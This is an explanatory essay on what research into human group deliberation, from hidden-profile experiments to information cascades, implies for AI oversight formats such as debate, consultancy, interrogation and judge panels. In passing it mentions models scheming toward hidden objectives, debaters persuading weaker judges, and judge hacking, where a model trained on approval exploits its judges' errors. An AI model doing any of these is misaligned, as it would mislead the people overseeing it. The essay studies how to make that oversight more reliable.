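# When dialogue improves or degrades judgment: what research on human deliberation implies for AI alignment

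## Dialogue as a way of judging AI, and how to tell whether it helped

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Much of this work consists of judging whether a model's answer is right, whether the model behaved honestly in a test, or whether a proposed safety method would still work on a more capable system. Researchers now make many of these judgments through dialogue. They have two AI systems argue in front of a judge, question a model about its own answers, or put a proposal to a panel of experts or other models. Psychologists have studied similar discussions among people for decades, and have found that discussion sometimes brings out a fact that only one member of a group knew and sometimes spreads one member's mistake to everyone else.

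### The formats

The best-known format is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can follow both. Proponents hope that when both sides argue well, the most convincing argument is also true. In alignment work, the question might be whether a model's code contains a flaw. Developers can use the judge's verdict as a reward in training.

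Some researchers also use "debate" for a round-robin discussion among several models that ends in a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish the two uses. The distinction is useful because models in a round-robin have to reach a judgment themselves, while a debater only has to convince someone else.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer that experimenters assign it, and in many versions the judge can question it before deciding. In the usual arrangement, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, the assigned answer is right half the time. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, since it resembles the ordinary case of a person with one AI adviser. But an adviser that must defend a wrong answer half the time is rather artificial. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable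 oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses the answer it defends. Weak judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the AI chose correctly, and much worse when it chose wrongly, so which format works better depends on how often the AI is right.

Evaluators can also question the model under test about its answers or actions, to decide whether to accept its account without seeing its internal workings. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organizer and a model that claims its schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and uses fixed records to check whether the schedule meets it. If there are J requirements and the schedule violates at least one, the check finds a violation with probability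 at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in its defence. There is no such known minimum probability when a question produces only a fluent explanation.

Panels of experts take on larger questions, such as whether an alignment proposal is sound or a new model is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the end product an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). This estimate can come from a long meeting or from a survey of research staff who never discuss it. Panels of models mostly grade outputs, which are too numerous for a human panel to read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using judges from different model families and taking a majority vote, treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence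 and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence.

### Deliberation and aggregation

In deliberation, people or models exchange reasons and must reach a judgment, individually or as a group. Aggregation combines judgments by a rule, such as an average or a vote, without discussion. Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, say the two methods improve accuracy in different ways. Aggregation reduces error because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. It works best when judgments are independent, meaning that each member records one before learning anyone else's. Deliberation pools information, so a group can draw a conclusion from facts that no single member had all of, which averaging separate guesses cannot do.

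People who share their facts usually share their opinions as well, and then their errors stop being independent. Some procedures try to share some information while preserving some independence. In the Delphi technique, for instance, experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, often without meeting.

### Four baselines

Suppose a panel discusses a question and comes out with a fairly accurate answer. That is no credit to the discussion if the members would have done as well without it. There are four things to compare the answer with:

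1. The average member, meaning how accurate the members were, on average, before they talked.
2. The average of the initial judgments, or their majority vote if the question is yes-or-no. This costs only the arithmetic.
3. The best member. If one expert beat the group, it would have been better to ask that expert alone, provided someone could have picked the expert out beforehand.
4. A second try without discussion. People revise their answers when someone asks them again, so part of what looks like the effect of talking may be the effect of thinking twice.

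When a single judge hears a debate, the average member's accuracy and the initial average are both the judge's accuracy before the debate.

Experiments often omit a control group that answers again without discussion, but Hastie and colleagues included one. They put about 300 Chicago students into teams of three and had them estimate quantities, such as the height of the world's tallest building, three times. Some teams had no contact, some saw one another's estimates after each round, and some also exchanged reasons. Exchanging reasons made members' answers converge the most, but it did much less for accuracy. The teams with feedback looked more accurate than those without on seven of ten questions, but the differences were statistically significant on only three. These counts come from a draft written before the analysis was complete, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The gap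 between convergence and accuracy matters because someone watching a real panel can see its members converge but usually can't tell how accurate they are.

A missing measurement can also give discussion credit for something else. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded human judges' answers before they read an AI debate, after they read it, and once more after they had talked it over in small groups. Accuracy went from 52% to 63% and then to 62%. With only the first and last figures, an observer would have put the whole rise down to the group discussion. (The rise itself did not survive the correction for multiple tests.)

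### Why the initial average is hard to beat

A group that reports the mean of its members' estimates always does at least as well as its average member, if squared error is the measure. This is algebra and has nothing to do with how good the group is. Write $x_i$ for the $n$ estimates, $m$ for their mean and $T$ for the truth. Each member's error splits into two parts, $x_i - T = (x_i - m) + (m - T)$. Square this and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and rearranging leaves

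$$(m-T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2$$

The squared error of the group mean equals the mean squared individual error minus the variance of the estimates. For the same individual error, then, a group that disagrees more has a more accurate mean. Discussion usually lowers both individual error and variance, and it improves the mean only if individual error falls by more than the variance does.

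Take a quantity whose true value is 100, and three people who estimate it before and after talking.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 130 | 85, 90, 95 |
| Group mean | 100 | 90 |
| Mean squared individual error | 466.7 | 116.7 |
| Variance of the estimates | 466.7 | 16.7 |
| Squared error of the group mean | 0 | 100 |

Every member ends up at least as close to the truth as before. One goes from 20 off to 15 off, one stays at 10, and one goes from 30 to 5. Anyone who scored the members individually would call the discussion a success. But the group mean was exactly right and is now off by 10, because there is no longer a high guess to balance the two low ones. The members' mean squared error fell by 350, while the variance of their guesses fell by 450. The group's answer after discussion is only as accurate as the best member's initial guess, which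 was also off by 10.

The numbers are contrived, and we can't count on a real panel's errors cancelling exactly. But the example shows that whether discussion helped can depend on whether we measure the accuracy of the individual judges or of the panel's mean. Individual accuracy matters to someone training judges, while the mean matters to someone who will act on the panel's single estimate.

### Votes, and errors that voters share

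The Marquis de Condorcet published a similar result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. Suppose voters are independent and each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a majority of several voters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its accuracy falls toward zero as the group grows.

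Five independent voters reach a correct majority 68% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem because voting can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones and make weakly bad judgments worse.

Adding voters can make a majority vote less accurate even when each voter is right more than half the time on average. If voters are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where most of them make the same mistake, each voter is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 94% of the easy half and 32% of the hard half, or 63% overall. A very large panel would get nearly all of the easy half right and nearly all of the hard half wrong, for about 50% overall, which is worse than one voter picked at random. Averaging people's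 estimates has the same weakness, since it can't cancel an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

Panels of models seem prone to sharing the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 84 cases in which one judge model was confident and wrong. Three language models judged the same cases, and 96% to 97% of their verdicts gave the same wrong answer. Unless the reference labels were wrong, a rule that treats unanimous verdicts as high-confidence would have accepted most of these errors.

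### What makes alignment questions harder

Every comparison so far needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer the experimenter can score against. For the most important questions in alignment, there usually isn't one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply about the model. Bowkis and colleagues count that judgment among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In Condorcet's terms, this could mean a panel whose members are each right less than half the time. Other sciences recover from shared misjudgments because later experiments expose them. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone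 finds the mistake.

Irving and Askell pointed out in 2019 that if researchers had a source of truth for these questions, they would train models on it directly, but without one they cannot measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They proposed experimenting on questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles that a computer can score, and Carro and colleagues used facts about little-known technologies. These experiments measure accuracy, but applying their results to a question like "is this model safe to deploy?" requires assuming that they transfer to domains where answers are harder to check, which Elasky and colleagues call a hypothesis.

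AI debaters and consultants also differ from the Chicago students, who answered everyday estimation questions, with prizes for the most accurate. A debater or consultant may know far more than the judge, and its task is to persuade the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes a good enough judge better but turns a weaker judge's biases against that judge, though they call this only an intuition. An AI system trained on a judge's approval can also learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is known as judge hacking.

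### Why the AI Security Institute asks for social science

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built a research programme around these difficulties. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that every stage of making a model safe involves human judgment, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system, and that hardly anyone has studied the cognitive and social properties of those judgments. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgments are biased and vary with context. Their values differ and are disputed. They have limited attention and can review only a limited number of cases. They have limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they can verify answers only within their own expertise.

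Psychologists have long studied some of these bottlenecks. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper by an overlapping group (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), cites experiments in which an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer, and in which an irrelevant number pulls their estimates toward it. Developers train models on human ratings that are open to the same distortions. Other bottlenecks get worse as models improve. One is verification, as when a rater cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Another is attention, as when an auditor has to find one rare failure in nearly faultless output. Dialogue could plausibly help the rater, since a second system can point to the faulty line, but it does little for the auditor, who would have even more to read.

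AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda treats this as a design problem. It assumes that a model has more expertise than its human raters, and that the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle even if the raters can't see it immediately. The problem is how to organize the raters, and any weaker AI assistants they have, so that their judgments still push the model toward good outputs. AISI leaves several questions open, including whether to weight raters by their confidence, which questions to a strong model best reveal that it is wrong, and whether people can tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one criticizes the other. It also asks whether raters should discuss their preferences before they rate. AISI cites a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which discussion had an outsize effect on a crowd's accuracy, but that experiment didn't involve AI.

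## Deciding whether the question is one that discussion can settle

Whether raters should talk before they rate depends a good deal on what they are rating. A group member who solves an arithmetic puzzle can show the others that the answer is right by going through the steps, but the group can't tell this year which forecast of next year's oil price is right. Psychologists use the term demonstrability for how far someone with the right answer can show others that it is right.

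### When one correct member is enough

Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrability in 1986:

1. The members agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. They have enough information to work out the answer within that system. A single equation with two unknowns fails here.
3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognize the right answer when someone proposes it.
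4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why.

On highly demonstrable problems, groups tend to follow a pattern called "truth wins", in which the group adopts the right answer if even one member has it. On matters of judgment, they come closer to "majority wins". If five people each have a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, a truth-wins group will be right 67% of the time, which is the chance that at least one member solves it ($1 - 0.8^5$). A majority-wins group will be right only 6% of the time, which is the chance that three or more members solve it, so discussion does no better than a vote. On some problems, a correct member needs one ally before the others accept the answer, and the same five people would then be right 26% of the time.

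### The Wason task

The best-known evidence for "truth wins" comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

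Only 10% to 20% of people solve the Wason selection task alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it. Other researchers found smaller but still large gains. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's study, for example, the success rate rose from 9% to 50%. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to guess how well groups would do on the task, and even specialists guessed too low.

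These results don't show that good arguments persuaded people. People who are right tend to be more confident, so the others may have followed whoever sounded sure. When Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two explanations using another logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly answer that it depends on Linda.

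In one experiment, people answered a puzzle online and then read a single written argument against their answer, which gave no sign of how confident its author was. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had been right switched. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were about as likely to switch as people who were less sure. In a control experiment, Trouche and colleagues altered the puzzle so that the same argument, word for word, supported a wrong answer. It persuaded only one of 26 people, so the wording alone can't explain why people switched in the first experiment.

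They then had Swiss students solve the puzzle alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% got it right. After discussion, 14 of 22 groups did. In 11 of the groups someone had understood the puzzle beforehand, and all 11 ended with the right answer, including five where one person had to convince a group that otherwise agreed. In four of the 11, the most confident member was someone who had been wrong. (Trouche and colleagues left out a group that had a correct member and still gave the wrong answer. Its members had followed the logic but objected that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

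This is strong evidence that people can recognize a good argument on a puzzle like this one. It is weaker evidence about other questions, because Trouche and colleagues deliberately picked problems on which arguments were most likely to win. They also counted an answer as correct only if the person could explain it, which excluded lucky guesses.

Discussion can fail to settle even simple arithmetic. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp, sells it, buys it back and sells it again. The children who solved it had added and subtracted the amounts in turn, which anyone in the group could have checked, but they convinced only 8 of 13 groups. When the most confident child was not one who had solved it, the group reached the right answer in 4 of 7 cases, compared with 11 of 12 on two other problems. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children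 understood the problem but found it hard to contradict a confident classmate defending the intuitive answer.

Arguments can also favour the wrong side. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), children did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had probably never learned. Trouche and colleagues point out that the wrong answer may have reflected a better grasp of the physics the children did know, so that the most sensible arguments supported it. The worry is that the same could happen in alignment, a young field where nobody can be sure that the necessary concepts exist yet.

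### Why people might reason better in company

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved for arguing, both to persuade others and to decide whether to be persuaded. On this view, people are lazy and one-sided when they build a case because they can put forward the first argument that seems good enough and leave opponents to find the flaws. Listeners should be choosier, since accepting a bad argument can harm them. In a 2016 review, Mercier argued that reasoning gives better results the more a group's members disagree, because they then spend more effort evaluating arguments and less producing them.

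Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

Some critics accept these experiments but dispute the evolutionary explanation. Groups might reason well because reasoning evolved for solving problems together, with persuasion as a by-product. For anyone setting up a panel, a more serious objection is that listeners are biased too. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and each side found the studies that agreed with it more convincing. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their own results, and suggest that the argument about Linda is so short that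 people see the point before they can think of an objection. If so, discussion should help much less when the arguments are long and leave room for objections, as most arguments about AI safety do.

### When nobody has the answer yet

In the puzzles, one person usually had the whole answer. Often the members of a group have only parts of it. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that they hold separately. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, describe a typical one, in which three people choose between two job candidates:

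| | Everyone knows | Each member alone also knows | What each member sees | What the group has in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 faults | 2 merits | 2 merits, 3 faults | 6 merits, 3 faults |
| Candidate B | 3 merits | 2 faults | 3 merits, 2 faults | 3 merits, 6 faults |

Candidate A is clearly better, but each member sees more merits than faults in B and more faults than merits in A, so all three would vote for B. Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar example about a criminal suspect. The members have to share their facts, so this looks like the ideal case for discussion.

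Groups are bad at combining facts that are divided among their members. Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were divided, 18% did. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each characteristic a numerical rating so that people would agree on what counted as a merit, and paid them for choosing the best candidate so that they would care about the choice. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

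Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts needed for the best decision are divided among group members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided than when everyone had all of them. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups decided better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew (a correlation of 0.56). The share of the discussion spent on such facts correlated more weakly with decision quality (0.25). These are correlations, but they suggest that mentioning each fact matters more than dwelling on it.

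One reason groups fail is that a fact everyone knows is more likely to come up, because more people can mention it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of three, a shared fact comes up 66% of the time and an unshared one 30% of the time. In the table above, the members would mention an average of about 2.0 faults and 1.8 merits of candidate A, and the reverse for B. Even someone who knew nothing beforehand and listened carefully to the whole discussion would lean slightly towards B. People also encourage one another to stick to familiar facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated a partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported their own preference.

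Sharing every fact doesn't solve the problem, however. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information first, then had them read the record of a discussion in which all the facts came up. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they gave more credit to facts that fitted what they already thought. Mercier and Sperber's critics worry about this bias in listeners.

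Repetition can mislead people who have no earlier preference to defend. Fiedler and colleagues played individuals a recording about four applicants for a shared flat, repeating the merits of a weak applicant and the faults of the strongest. Without the repetitions, people rated the strongest applicant at about 60 out of 100 and the weak one at 46. With the repetitions, they rated the strongest at 55 and the weak one at 60, even though the researchers had explicitly warned these listeners to ignore repetitions. Someone reading the transcript of a long panel meeting is in much the same position.

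Groups do better if they exchange facts before preferences. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of the groups that did so found the best answer, compared with 7% of those that started with preferences. Groups also do better if they believe the evidence can answer the question. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery. All the groups had the same evidence, but 67% of those that believed it was enough to solve the mystery found the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed they could only make a judgment. People seem to search harder for facts when they think an answer can be demonstrated, and to settle for comparing opinions when they don't.

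Discussion can only pool what members know. Hastie and colleagues expect it to add little when everyone has the same evidence, such as when people estimate the number of beans in a jar they can all see. They expect the same when nobody has much evidence, such as when American students estimate the population density of Switzerland.

### Complex tasks and the best member

Most of these experiments use small problems, so they may understate what groups can do. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) had participants assign students to rooms, making the assignment as valuable as possible while obeying rules about who could live near whom. The experiment varied the task's complexity by changing the number of students, rooms and rules, and kept everything else the same.

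On the most complex versions of the task, groups were as fast as their fastest members. The quality of the groups' solutions fell as complexity rose, but their speed more than made up for it, according to *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, a summary from the researchers' own university, the University of Pennsylvania. Groups were more efficient than even their most efficient member on complex tasks, but not on simple ones.

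The group improved on its best member, which is a hard baseline to beat, but the gain was in efficiency. Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly wants the right answer and can wait another day for it. The result is more useful for work that people can divide, such as reading thousands of transcripts for signs of deception, where a group might cover material that no single expert would get through.

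### Sorting questions about AI

Before holding a discussion, it's worth asking whether a participant who has the right answer could show that it's right, and whether the participants know different things. Alignment questions vary a lot on both counts. What follows extrapolates from studies of puzzles and hiring tasks, so anyone who relies on it should check it on questions like their own that have known answers.

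Finding errors in code or in a mathematical proof is close to the ideal case for discussion, because whoever finds one can usually supply an input that makes the program fail or point to the line that doesn't follow. One correct reviewer should be enough, so it makes sense to have many people or models search separately and then discuss what they found. A majority vote would throw out a bug that only one of five reviewers had noticed.

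Showing that a program has no bugs is much harder than showing that it has one. No single example can prove it, and a panel that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can settle whether the proof is valid without discussion, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they needed. If a proof is so long that only one panel member can follow it, the others can't recognize a correct objection and will probably go by how sure that member sounds.

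A missing step in a safety argument is often a hidden profile. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack because it failed a test of hacking skills. One reviewer knows that the test gave the model an hour. Another knows that customers will be able to run it for days. Neither fact is alarming alone, and both reviewers have read the same reassuring summary. Once they combine these facts, everyone can see that the test doesn't support the conclusion. Discussion can help a lot here, provided reviewers list what they know before saying whether the argument convinces them. Asking them to imagine that the model has caused harm and explain how may also help. When Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong, the groups shared more information and made better decisions. Reviewers may still disagree about how much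 a gap matters, which is harder to demonstrate than the gap itself.

Discussion to consensus is poorly suited to forecasting how training will generalise, such as whether a model that learned to be honest on questions people can check will also be honest on questions they can't. Researchers have no agreed theory that gives the answer, and the evidence doesn't determine it. Someone who happens to be right can't prove it to the others, so the majority or the most confident member will probably prevail. As with the children and angular speed, the better-sounding arguments may even favour the wrong answer. Discussion can still bring out results that only some of the forecasters have seen and reveal when two people mean different things by "honest". After that, the forecasters' separate estimates are probably more useful than their consensus. Groups can also look for a narrower question that an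 experiment could answer, such as whether honesty carried over in a particular smaller model.

Value judgments have no ground truth of this kind. Whether a model should tell an adult how to do something legal but dangerous depends partly on how one weighs freedom against safety. Hastie and colleagues separate disputes about what is true from disputes about what to prefer, and limit their claims about accuracy to the former. Most real disagreements mix the two, and discussion can help to separate them. Two raters may discover that they want the same thing and disagree only about how many people would get hurt, which someone can look up or study. If they still disagree after that, persuading one of them doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Discussion may have other benefits, since people are more willing to accept and carry out decisions they helped to make, as Nicholson and colleagues note.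 But a developer who trains a model on the agreed verdict should keep a record of the original disagreement, because the agreement may reflect which raters took part more than what people in general want.

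## Recording independent judgments before anyone talks

A panel can record its original disagreement only if its members write down their views before they start talking, because once people have heard one another, nobody can work out what each would have said alone. These independent judgments also provide a baseline for judging whether the discussion helped. They also guard against a type of mistake that a panel can make even when no member is careless, biased or afraid to disagree.

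### How eleven people can agree on the word of two

Suppose a chair asks eleven reviewers in turn whether a safety test is sound. Each has examined the test separately and formed a private view that has a two-in-three chance of being right. Each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them, and wants to give the answer more likely to be right.

The first reviewer states her private view. The second does too, assuming he goes with his own view when the two disagree and the evidence is tied. Now suppose both said "sound", and the third reviewer privately thinks the test is flawed. She has two views against her one, all equally reliable, so she is more likely to be right if she says "sound" as well. The fourth reviewer knows she would have said that whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in and also says "sound", as does everyone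 after him. Economists call this an information cascade. Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Reviewers start copying, and a cascade begins, once one answer is two ahead of the other. The first two reviewers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split, and the next two start from a tie with the same odds. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. By the time the eleventh reviewer speaks, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun.

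If the eleven had written down their private views and the chair had counted them, the majority would have been wrong only 12% of the time. The gap widens with more people. A majority of 101 independent reviewers would be wrong less than one time in a thousand, while a cascade among 101 would still be wrong one time in five.

A cascade also misleads anyone who reads the minutes, which look the same whether the reviewers judged independently or copied each other. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, eleven independent reviewers who all said "sound" would make the odds about 2,000 to 1 that the test was sound, but the odds would be only 4 to 1 if nine of them had copied the first two.

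Real reviewers usually give reasons, and a good reason can stop a cascade. But panels often ask each member in turn for a quick opinion, and a panel of language models answering in turn in a shared conversation has the same structure.

### What seeing other people's answers does

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's answers and nothing else. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them for figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest.

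When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's combined estimate didn't get significantly more accurate. The true figure also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider would have had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle to be sure of capturing it. Yet the students were more confident than when they saw no other answers. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a panel, because people usually treat close agreement and confidence as signs of good advice.

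"Undermine" is a bit strong, though, because the groups' error didn't rise and, if anything, fell slightly. By the formula for a group mean's error, if variance drops while the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that Farrell confirmed this by reanalyzing the same data.

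The choice of average also made a large difference in the Zurich data. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. The median of the students' first estimates was 130, but the mean was 2,644 because a few students guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean (average the logarithms, then convert back), which gave 132. A panel whose members could be wrong by a factor of ten should use the geometric mean or the median.

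In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied to Lorenz and colleagues, arguing that the effect of seeing others' answers depends on whether the network has a centre. In their experiment, described in Becker's dissertation, they put 1,040 people into networks of 40. Each person saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and could then revise their own estimate twice. Another 320 people revised without seeing anyone else's answers. In half the networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

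In the networks without a centre, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the error of the group mean also fell, by 10%. That error didn't change among the people who saw no one else's estimates. The group mean probably improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less, so the others moved towards them. In the networks with a centre, the group mean's error fell by 43% when the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

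Open discussions tend to centre on some people, because they talk more or persuade better than others. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) compared three minutes of open chat with several rounds of exchanging only numbers. The 4,000 participants were split into groups of twenty, and each group answered one question. Neither method reliably made groups more accurate. The group mean moved closer to the truth in 54% of the groups that chatted and 45% of those that exchanged numbers.

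Whether chat improved a group's estimate depended largely on where its members had started. Suppose five people guess 60, 70, 80, 90 and 200, for a mean of 100. If the truth is 85, four of the five are on the truth's side of the mean, so whoever dominates the discussion will probably pull the mean in the right direction. If the truth is 120, only one is, so the pull will probably be in the wrong direction. Chat improved 69% of the groups in which most members started on the truth's side, but only 40% of those in which most started on the other side. Starting positions made little difference to the groups that exchanged numbers, but those groups improved only when their more accurate members were also the ones who held firm, so the 10% gain in the earlier experiment can't be relied on.

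A chair can see how the initial estimates are spread, even without knowing which side of the mean the truth is on. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that concentrated influence tended to help when the initial estimates had a long tail of extreme values, and to hurt when they didn't. With a long tail, a few wild guesses distort the mean, and an influential person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them. The spread therefore gives a chair some idea of whether a discussion might help, provided someone recorded the estimates beforehand. Still, taking the median is a simpler way to deal with wild guesses than letting one person dominate the meeting.

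### Several small groups

The most striking evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which AISI cites in its research agenda. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, an audience of 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who wrote down the group's answers and stayed out of the discussion. The groups discussed four of the eight questions, with one minute to agree on each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

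Most groups had at least one member's answers missing, so the main results come from 280 complete groups (1,400 people). The mean of four group answers had 49% less error than the mean of all 1,400 initial answers.

Averaging even 1,400 guesses leaves the error that people share. Discussion apparently reduced that error, since the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' initial estimates, though the evidence for this difference is modest. One group's answer was no better than the average of five initial estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion gave an advantage only when the answers of three or more groups were averaged.

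The improvement didn't come from having a second try. On the four questions nobody had discussed, averaging the revised answers instead of the initial ones reduced error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tried applying seven formulas to the initial estimates, including taking the median and following the most confident member, but none reproduced the groups' accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, four group answers again beat the whole auditorium. Those students said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. People aren't always good at reporting how they reached a decision, but this account fits with the failure of the formulas.

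After the discussions, people's answers varied less within groups and more between them, because each group had settled on its own answer. Navajas and colleagues therefore averaged the revised answers of people from different groups. The error of this average was 26% lower than when the same number of people were drawn from whole groups.

To see why, split each person's error after discussion into three parts: an error $b$ that everyone shares, an error that only the person's own group shares, with variance $g$, and an error that is the person's own, with variance $s$. With $m$ groups of $k$ people, and independent errors, the expected squared error of the overall mean is

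$$b^2 + \frac{g}{m} + \frac{s}{mk}$$

Suppose $b^2$ is 4, $g$ is 16 and $s$ is 20. If twenty people all talk together, the expected squared error is 4 + 16 + 1 = 21. If they talk in four groups of five, it is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, because the mistakes that separate groups talk themselves into partly cancel, while a single group's mistake counts in full. Splitting people up doesn't reduce $b$; only better information or better reasoning can.

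The formula assumes that a group of twenty errs about as much as a group of five, and Navajas and colleagues didn't run one big discussion for comparison. Mercier and Claidière (2022), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, studied big discussions, with 1,958 people in groups of 22 to 212. Discussion improved individual answers on logical, mathematical and factual problems. It also improved the combined answer on logical and mathematical problems, and either improved it or made no difference on factual ones. So a big meeting isn't necessarily harmful, but splitting it into several discussions gives some protection if one of them goes wrong.

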